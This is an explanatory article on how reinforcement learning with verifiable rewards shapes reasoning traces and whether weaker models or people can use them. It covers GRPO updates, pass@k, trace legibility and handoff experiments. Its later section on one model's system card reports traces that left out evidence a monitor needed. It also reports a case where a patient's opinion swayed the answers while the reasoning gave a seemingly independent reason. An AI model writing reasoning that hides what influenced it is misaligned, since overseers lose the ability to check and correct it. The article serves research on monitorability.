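# Can weaker models and people use the reasoning that reinforcement learning gives strong models?

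## What reinforcement learning rewards, and what it means for a weaker reader to use the result

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming exercises with tests. It follows a long first stage of training in which the model learns to predict existing text. In RLVR, the model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant method for training reasoning models, which write out intermediate text (a reasoning trace, or chain of thought) before answering.

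The gains can be very large. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Those figures describe the model working alone. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (June 2026), Jiao, Singhal, West and Anderson write that "whether weaker agents and humans can actually harness this capability is far less certain." They doubt it because the training objective can raise a model's score without keeping its reasoning compatible with anyone weaker. Following a single training step shows why.

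### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each solution against others that the same model wrote for the same problem.

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360. The answer is 24, and the trainer has it on file. The model writes four solutions, and an automatic checker compares each final answer with 24 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The four solutions here are invented:

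| Solution | What the text looks like | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent, multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 | 24 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Fragments in two languages, no visible factorization | 24 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Same tidy method as A, but miscopies 2³ as 2² and multiplies 3 × 3 × 2 | 18 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Lists divisors one by one and misses two | 22 | 0 | −1 |

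The last column holds the group-relative advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update for each solution:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The mean is 0.5. For right-or-wrong rewards, with m correct solutions in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(m(G − m))/G, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out. With two correct out of four that comes to √4/4 = 0.5, so a correct solution gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which would give about ±0.87 here. That changes the size of the step and nothing else.)

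Every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution then receives that solution's advantage. The optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of A and B more likely in their contexts and those of C and D less likely. Clipping limits this change by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far in one step. At a common setting, making a favoured token more likely no longer increases the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. The KL penalty also limits the change, by lowering the objective as the model moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

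If only one of the four solutions had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73, and the other three would each have received −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, a group of G solutions has this outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick calculate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. With RLVR, a model therefore learns mainly from problems it already solves some of the time.

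### What the reward leaves out

Solutions A and B receive the same advantage, although a person could follow A and would get little from B. Solution C, which explains the method well but contains one slip, receives the same penalty as D. Bay and Yearick prove that, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the update from one problem equals σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, s₊ is the average direction of parameter change that would make the correct solutions more likely, and s₋ is the same average for the incorrect ones. A solution's wording affects these directions, but only the checker's mark determines whether the model moves toward that wording or away from it.

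Training doesn't necessarily make reasoning harder to read. If clear steps lead to correct answers more often than muddled ones, the reward will indirectly favour clear steps. But the objective has no term that would preserve clarity if it stopped improving the score.

The KL penalty comes nearest to such a term, because it pulls the model toward text that an earlier version of itself would have written. In practice the pull can be weak. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference changed as the model did. DeepSeek also added a format reward, which required the model to place its reasoning between designated tags but did not restrict its content. DeepSeek chose to train "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself" because it hypothesized that human patterns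 of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

The resulting traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. Accuracy fell slightly. The reward addressed only the most visible problem, since a trace can be in one language throughout and still be impossible to follow.

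*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether rewards for final answers produce reasoning that someone else could use. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training. To measure causal importance, they cut the trace off at successive points, forced an answer, and recorded how far the probability of the model's final answer differed from its value after the full trace. A result near zero means that the model had in effect settled on the answer before it began to reason. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without, to see whether it reached the same answer both times.

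Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On matrix puzzles the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to outlines that restated the task. On geometry problems the traces gained concrete content, such as slopes and line equations, and both measures rose. Both also rose reliably where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The effect of the reward therefore depends on the task. When Yu and colleagues added sufficiency to the reward, the traces improved on both measures and accuracy held, which suggests that on tasks like these, training can reward usable reasoning with little loss of accuracy. However, the reader in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, a capable model, and a trace that suffices for it might not suffice for a weaker one. A low sufficiency score also doesn't prove that a weaker model couldn't use the trace, since a model continuing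 a trace would normally have the question too.

### Pass@k and the size of the gain

How much a model has gained also depends on how many attempts it may make. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n solutions, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

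pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct solution. With ten solutions of which two are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 20%. For k = 3 there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible selections, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong solutions, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 49%; Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased.

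Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if the user can't tell which one. Codex-S, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, produced at least one working program for 77.5% of test problems when it had 100 attempts at each. When Chen and colleagues instead picked one program per problem without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability per token, the chosen program worked for 44.5% of problems. A user with no way to check the programs would have a success rate much closer to the lower figure.

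The measure matters because RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose the base model (the model before RLVR) solves one problem half the time and a harder one 5% of the time. After training, it solves the easier problem 95% of the time and never solves the harder one. Average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. But with 50 attempts, the base model almost always solves the easier problem and solves the harder one 92% of the time, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

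*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pattern pass@k inversion. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which problems share a set of strategies. It proves that, in this model, once the strategies have specialized, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early hint of the pattern when it found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes among sampled answers but not pass@k.

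This pattern has exceptions. Jiao and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO and found pass@k above the base model's at every k up to 32, but they did not test larger values of k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with many samples. Ordinary RLVR struggles to do this because a group in which every attempt fails produces no update.

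A weaker reader's difficulty depends on what training changed. If training mostly made a model reliable at solutions its base version already found occasionally, the base version may have been able to write almost everything in those solutions itself, and its difficulty is telling good attempts from bad ones. If training led the model to new solutions, the reader has to follow steps it would probably never have tried.

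### Five ways to use a stronger model's work

A weaker reader can use a strong model's answer in several ways, and some demand more of the reader than others. The easiest is to trust the answer. Someone who wants the number of divisors of 360 can copy down 24 without following the reasoning, so solution B serves as well as solution A. If the strong model is right 80% of the time, a reader who copies its answers will be too, but won't know which 20% are wrong.

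Continuing partial work requires more of the weaker model, which receives a reasoning trace up to some point and has to finish it. Under Jiao and colleagues' working definition, a model's output is intelligible to another agent if that agent can continue from it without derailing the solution. The difficulty depends largely on where the trace is cut off. After "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5" the weaker model still has to know what to do with the exponents, whereas after "4 × 3 × 2 =" it only has to multiply. A model that continues faithfully will also carry solution C's mistaken "3 × 3 × 2" through to 18, so skill at continuing sound work is no evidence that a model can notice errors.

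In joint work, the stronger model (the senior) and the weaker one (the junior) take turns. The senior can repair the junior's mistakes, so a pair may do well even if the junior understands very little of what the senior writes. Joint work can also fail where one-way continuation succeeds, because the senior has to build on text it would not have written. Jiao and colleagues train a senior for this situation, using a frozen copy of its base model as the junior.

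Learning can be measured only by testing the junior without the strong model, because a junior that scores well in a pair may fall back to its old level when it works alone. Conversely, a student who reads many worked solutions may learn the rule about exponents and do better on the next test, yet still be unable to take over a difficult solution halfway through. For a language model, learning normally means distillation, which is training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs or token probabilities. A model that can't continue a given trace might improve after training on thousands like it.

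Checking means accepting correct work and rejecting incorrect work, so a single accuracy figure describes it poorly. If the senior is right 80% of the time, a checker who approves everything is also right 80% of the time but catches no errors. Checking can also be far easier than any of the other uses except trust. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97, but doing so won't make them better at factoring the next number. Yu and colleagues point out that a trace can be easy to verify and still have no causal link to the model's conclusion. That is a serious defect for someone who wants to know how the model decides, though not for someone who only wants a valid proof.

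Weak-to-strong supervision uses the judgements of a weaker model or person to train or check a strong model. It matters most when the strong model's work is better than its supervisor could have produced. The supervisor's mistakes may then enter the training or let bad work through.

### Uplift and compatibility gap

Two numbers measure how much of a strong model's ability carries over to a weaker party. Uplift is the weaker party's score with the strong model's help minus its score alone. The compatibility gap is the strong model's score alone minus the score when a weaker party must use or share the strong model's reasoning.

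In an invented example, the junior solves 40% of a set of problems alone, the senior solves 80% alone, and together they solve 60%. The uplift is 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the compatibility gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. The pair's score is 60/80 = 75% of the senior's, a percentage called handoff robustness when the two models take turns.

Uplift and gap always add up to the difference between the two solo scores, which is 40 points here. Someone who knows only the uplift or only the gap, and not the solo scores, can't tell whether the pair made up most of that difference or hardly any of it. (Research on weak-to-strong supervision reports a fraction of similar form, called performance gap recovered.) The next table compares the first pair with three other invented pairs.

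| Pair | Junior alone | Senior alone | Together | Uplift | Gap | Share of senior's score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair above | 40% | 80% | 60% | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| Near equals | 75% | 80% | 76% | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Far apart | 10% | 90% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 56% |
| Modest senior | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 0 | 100% |

If a study reported only the share kept, the near equals would look like an excellent partnership, even though the help added one point. The pair that is far apart has the largest uplift in the table but also loses the most of what its senior can do. The pair with the modest senior has no gap, yet it solves fewer problems than the first pair, so a training method could close the gap simply by making the senior worse. The share kept is also misleading when compared with zero. In the first pair, the junior alone reaches 50% of the senior's score, so the 75% should be compared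 with that.

If the trace contains the final answer, the junior can copy it, and the uplift then measures how much the junior trusts the trace. This is why Yu and colleagues delete the answer before they show a trace to their verifier. A pair that scores well at pass@8, which requires only one correct answer in eight attempts, may also be of little use to a person who gets one answer and has no way to check it.

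To measure how much reinforcement learning contributed to these figures, someone would have to repeat the test with the senior's base model in the senior's place. Suppose that before RLVR the first pair's senior scored 60% alone and 58% with the junior, and that training then added 20 points to the senior's score alone but only 2 points to the pair's score. A study that tested only the trained senior would still report an uplift of 20 points for the junior, even though the junior would have gained 18 of those points with the base model.

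## What measurements of reasoning text show after reinforcement learning

In January 2025, DeepSeek's report on R1-Zero showed that a model can get much better at mathematics while its reasoning mixes languages and becomes hard to read. The report did not establish how common such text is in other models or whether a model needs it to reach its answers. Arun Jose studied both questions in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) by comparing 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

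### How legible the traces are

Jose split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had a language model score each chunk, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. Text that scored 3 was somewhat condensed, and text that scored above 5 was difficult to follow. One trace from DeepSeek-R1, on how many products a chemical reaction can yield, begins in ordinary English. A chunk that scored 5 contains the phrase "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", which has a composer's name in the middle of a chemical term. In a chunk that scored 8, most of the words have nothing to do with chemistry, though the answer is still there.

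Ten of the 14 were reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, QwQ and Qwen3-235B, sometimes wrote illegible traces but always returned to legible text. The traces of the other six, Claude models from the American company Anthropic, stayed legible. Illegible text usually came late in the trace. It was also more common on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length.

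Reinforcement learning is a likely cause of the illegible text. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same pretrained model as R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegibly. But V3 is not a reasoning model, and illegibility increases over the course of a trace, so some of the difference may come from length. Jose doubts that the models simply lose coherence in long texts, because they write fluently again as soon as they begin the final answer.

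The Claude models show that strong reasoning doesn't require illegible text, but not that RLVR leaves text legible, because Anthropic may have used less RLVR for long reasoning. Jose suspects this because Claude's scores rise less than other models' when the models write out their reasoning. Qwen3 is also hard to interpret because Alibaba trained it on clean traces in two separate stages, one of them after a stage of reinforcement learning.

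### Whether the odd text does any work

Jose tested whether QwQ used its illegible text by cutting each trace where it first became illegible, giving the legible opening to another copy of the model, and forcing an immediate answer. Incorrect answers rose by 36%, so QwQ gained something from the text after the cut. But the cut also removed any legible reasoning that came later, and a model forced to stop halfway often does worse even when its whole trace is legible. A fairer test would also cut legible traces at similar points.

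Hard questions produce both more illegible text and more mistakes, which could make illegible text seem to cause mistakes when it doesn't. Jose's second test avoids this problem by having QwQ answer every question 100 times and comparing legible and illegible attempts at the same question. The illegible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation between legibility and success was close to zero (r = 0.061).

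These results could mean that the odd text helps the model reach its answers, as the first test suggests. Or the text could be a by-product, since GRPO also reinforces tokens that merely happened to be in a successful solution. Jose favours an explanation between the two, called vestigial reasoning, in which the odd tokens may contain no readable reasoning but still help the model, for example by giving it more steps of computation before it has to answer.

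Whether a weaker reader can use the text depends on which explanation is right. If the text is a compressed notation, another model might learn it. If it is debris, an editor could delete it and leave the rest usable. If it only gives the model that wrote it more computation, translating it wouldn't help, because the useful part isn't in the words. The missing correlation is evidence against a private notation that works better than ordinary language, but it doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. A legibility score also doesn't measure transfer utility (how often a weaker model reaches the right answer from part of a trace), since a grader may understand text that a weaker model can't continue.

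### Whether the model uses what it writes

A clear trace may still contribute nothing to the answer, which is why Yu and colleagues measured causal importance as well as sufficiency. For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer when it has to answer after only the first k tokens. Then

causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

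JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint between them. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the model's eventual answer and anything else. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Suppose a model ends up assigning 95% probability to its answer. If that probability was 5% throughout the first half of the trace and 95% throughout the second, the divergence is 0.49 in the first half and 0 in the second, and causal importance is about 0.25. If the probability was already 90% at the first token and stayed there almost to the end, causal importance is about 0.005.

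The sufficiency score for a task is the share of its traces that pass the test with GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive measure, because a trace can pass without containing every step. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with another strong verifier made little difference.

After RLVR, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Tasks on which the model's reasoning was sufficient before training tended to stay that way (a rank correlation of 0.62). Causal importance before training was also correlated with causal importance afterward, but less strongly (0.40). Larger gains in accuracy were associated with larger gains in sufficiency but had no clear relation to causal importance.

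In the most telling experiment, Yu and colleagues trained the same model again with the same settings, but made it answer without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one that reasoned. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the model that reasoned was 18 points ahead. So on some tasks, RLVR had improved the model's parameters, and the reasoning text contributed almost nothing to the result. A weaker reader could copy the answers on those tasks but couldn't learn the skill from the trace, however well it was written.

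Training the model before RLVR can raise causal importance and sufficiency on the same tasks. For eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on explanations that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if for a student, leaving out the final answers. After 64 such examples and then RLVR, causal importance reached about 0.4 and sufficiency about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 after RLVR alone. Accuracy was also higher. Some of that gain may come from what the model learned from o3-mini, so the experiment doesn't show that better reasoning by itself made the model more accurate.

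The other remedy is to add sufficiency to the reward, but a model could then raise its score by repeating the question in the trace. To check for this, Yu and colleagues deleted paraphrases of the question before giving the trace to the verifier, and sufficiency still improved.

The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were puzzles that a model can learn to solve without writing out intermediate steps. Long mathematical problems are harder to solve that way.

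### How much of the text changes

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B, token by token, with two versions of it after RLVR. SimpleRL constrained the model fairly tightly during training, while DAPO had no KL penalty and allowed larger increases in a token's probability. At every position in the trained models' solutions to 2024 AIME problems, the researchers gave the base model the same preceding text and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predictions for the next token and the trained model's.

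The divergence between the base and trained models' predictions was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Where the models disagreed, the trained model's top prediction was usually among the base model's top three. Supervised training on example solutions changed the predictions at many more positions, so further training does not always change so few.

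The researchers then tested whether these few tokens matter. One model wrote the solution, and the other supplied the next token wherever their predictions differed by more than a set amount. The results for the 2024 AIME were:

| Trained version | Model that writes most of the text | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
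| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

The base model scored about as well as the SimpleRL model when it used a few dozen tokens from that model. The SimpleRL model lost its whole advantage when it used a similar number of tokens from the base model. On the 2025 AIME, 13 tokens per solution raised the base model's score from about 5% to more than 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's score.

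The base model's tokens were mostly plausible, and a human reader might see many of them as interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Someone comparing the two versions at that point would often not see why only one led to the answer. So a person can read every sentence of a solution easily and still miss what the trained model does better.

These solutions look very different from the illegible traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The amount and kind of training probably matter, since even here DAPO, which had looser limits and scored much higher, changed far more of the text than SimpleRL did.

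### Whether the solutions were already there

If RLVR mostly changes which of several plausible tokens comes next, the base model might already be able to write the same solutions, only less often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it can in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base and trained models from several families on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while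 the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely solved. Lucky guesses can't explain most of the base model's successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems. On the much harder AIME, it had done so for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case.

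Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. With each, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A small KL penalty, which should keep a model closer to its base, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. When its sampling was as varied as the base model's, the trained model still fell behind when both had many attempts.

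Counting solved problems doesn't show that the two models solve them in the same way. For that, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability the model gives token t after reading the problem and all earlier tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range that the base model gave its own solutions, so they resembled the solutions the base model was most likely to write.

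This evidence is thinner than the pass@k evidence because it comes from only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions by each model to each problem. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, and *Sparse but Critical* found that the models differ mainly at a few of them. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives a probability of 0.9 to 980 of them and 0.05 to the other 20. Its perplexity is 1.18, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the chance that the base model would choose all 20 unlikely tokens is about one in 10²⁶. It might reach the answer in other words, but the low perplexity doesn't show that it often would.

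Two replies from 2026 argue that RLVR can do more. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, this becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. They tested this with invented algebraic systems that the models couldn't have seen before. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made some skills worse while it raised the average reward.

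Wang and colleagues call the ability to solve such a problem new because they count a model as unable to solve a problem if its success rate on that problem is below about 2.3%. They chose this figure because a model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a success rate no higher than that. But a model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 solutions, so they would usually count the same problem as one the base model can solve. Much of the disagreement is about how low a model's success rate can be before it counts as unable to solve a problem.

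In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching per attempt, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, each model solved 84.

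The trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. But this result depends on only six questions, five that only the trained model solved and one that only the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The flat result in mathematics doesn't support Yue and colleagues either, since there was little reason to expect the model to improve at something it wasn't trained on.

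The two sides are fairly close on whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning steps, which is the question that matters most to a weaker reader. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to steps that the base model could already take. Zhai and colleagues attribute it to strategies that the base model already used, with most of the improvement coming from how the agent combined what it found. None of this work suggests that RLVR fills solutions with steps that the base model could never have written.

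### Following a solution and producing one

The token experiments partly support the idea that a weaker reader should have little trouble with a solution the base model could have written itself. In one version, the trained model supplied only a limited number of tokens and the base model then finished alone. The base model's accuracy rose steadily as the limit increased, and even the first few tokens helped. The base model could evidently use a direction that it would rarely have chosen.

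But the researchers had to run the trained model alongside the base model to find where it needed help. A weaker model working from a finished text doesn't have this help and may not recognize the important choices when it reaches them.

Understanding the steps it is given also doesn't make a reader good at the remaining ones. In Wang and colleagues' example, suppose the base model is given the first three steps, all correct, and understands them perfectly. It still has to take two more steps, with a 30% chance of getting each right, so it finishes correctly 9% of the time. The trained model would finish correctly from the same point 49% of the time. The three steps help considerably, since the base model alone would succeed only 0.24% of the time, but a large compatibility gap remains even though the base model understood all the text it was given.

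Following reasoning can also be far easier than producing it. A reader who would never think of a particular substitution in an algebra problem may see at once that it works. Pass@k counts only what a model writes by itself, so neither a low score nor a high one is enough to tell whether a reader can follow the reasoning or continue it.

A solution within a model's range may not be readable. RLVR can reinforce only text that the model has sampled, so R1-Zero must have sampled its mixture of English and Chinese before RLVR could reinforce it. Yue and colleagues also compared models of the same size with the same pretraining, but in practice the reader is often a smaller model or a person, whose range of likely solutions may be quite different.

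One could separate these effects by giving the base model the beginnings of correct solutions to problems it almost never solves, some written by the trained model and some taken from the base model's own rare successes. If it completed both kinds equally often, the trained model's style would not be the obstacle.

### Reasoning text in the strongest models

Outsiders rarely have access to the base models or full traces of the strongest commercial models. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, comes mostly from visible notes and OpenAI's own tests.

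ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which a player has to work out the rules. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a shorthand that the model invented for the notes it carried from one turn to the next. Some of it is easy to read, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Other entries are hard to follow without an explanation. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, which the model identified by the numbers of their colours. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were unusually precise and dense. The model chose to keep these notes, so they don't show what its hidden reasoning looks like.

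ARC Prize also ran Astra in a second setting, which preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations. At the same "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with only its visible notes and 99.9% in the second setting. Astra apparently couldn't recover everything it needed from its own notes, although condensing long conversations may explain part of the difference. A weaker reader would presumably recover less from the same notes.

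OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of monitorability, meaning whether a second model can work out particular facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The monitor, an earlier OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol, had to tell, for example, whether a hint had influenced a model's answer, or which steps the model had taken on a mathematics problem with few possible routes. When given only the reasoning trace, Sol did worse with Astra's traces than with its own at most trace lengths.

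Most of the decline came from traces that were shorter or almost empty, or that left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when the traces were longer, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave what looked like an independent reason. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning acknowledged it less.

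The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked at legibility more directly. According to the system card, the institute found that Astra's style was more compressed than that of earlier models and its phrases were more often unclear, but a reader could generally understand the reasoning. These problems are milder than those in the worst traces in Jose's study.

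These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLVR, because they compare two different models, Astra and Sol, rather than one model before and after reinforcement learning. Astra's new design is another possible cause of the differences. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that a method OpenAI used to make Astra more efficient had alarmed safety researchers. OpenAI has disputed a report that a new technique may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, the company said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

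An earlier study, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), came closer to isolating the effect of training by following two of the company's large models as they trained. It found no material loss of monitorability on average, but on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the traces became shorter and monitorability fell.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives three reasons why reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has tried not to train the reasoning to look good, but it has to supervise many of these messages, which blurs the boundary between the two. Second, models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. Only the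 first reason is clearly connected to how companies reward models, and the third concerns pretraining, which comes before RLVR.

That last reason is also the hardest for a weaker reader to overcome. The UK institute tested models on competition mathematics without letting them write anything before the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half of those that take 30.9 minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. A company can train a model to write clearer traces, but they can't convey steps that the model never had to write down. A weaker reader would need a separate explanation from the model, and would have to judge whether it is sound without knowing whether it matches how the model found the answer.

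## Tests in which a weaker model continues or shares a stronger model's work

Researchers can give a weaker model a trace and count its correct answers. This tests whether the model can use the trace, not just whether a grader can read it. Most of the tests below use frozen models, which are not trained during the experiment, so any improvement comes from what the weaker model reads. In some tests, a weaker model finishes a trace that a stronger model began. In others, models exchange messages to solve a problem together.

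### Finishing a stronger model's trace

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. Each model attempted 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic questions from the American law school entrance test (LSAT). They left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because the companies release only summaries of their reasoning.

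The weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Neither had been explicitly trained to write out reasoning. The researchers gave a reader the problem and the first three sentences of a trace, then the first six, and so on to the end. Each time, the reader wrote up to 1,024 more tokens, continuing as if it had written the opening itself. If it gave no usable answer, the researchers prompted it for one. They used only traces that had led to the correct answer, and they report comparing the 12 models on problems that all of them had solved.

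The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the reader's average accuracy over the whole length of the trace:

first-order transfer utility = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x), summed over x in X

X is the set of points spaced every 2% along the trace, |X| is the number of points, and μ(x) is the share of continuations from the first x% of the trace that reach the right answer. A strong model's score is averaged over its traces and the two readers.

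A strong model could get a high score by stating the answer in its first sentence. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a measure of how evenly the help is spread:

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|

Here h(x) is the share of traces for which the reader first succeeds at point x, counting only traces from which it eventually succeeds. The numerator is the entropy of that distribution, which is highest when first successes are spread evenly over the trace. Dividing by log |X| puts the score between 0 and 1.

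In the following invented example, a reader continues ten traces from each of three strong models, starting from five different points along each trace. If the reader succeeds from one point, it also succeeds from every later point on that trace.

| Strong model | Correct continuations (out of 10) after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works steadily toward the answer | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.6 | 1 |
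| Skips the key steps until the end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| States the answer at once | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 0 |

The real traces helped considerably. Phi-3-Mini solved about 21% of MATH problems alone and averaged 53% when continuing traces. The two figures may not come from exactly the same problems, and the second includes continuations from the ends of traces, where the answer has usually already appeared.

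### Accuracy and transfer utility

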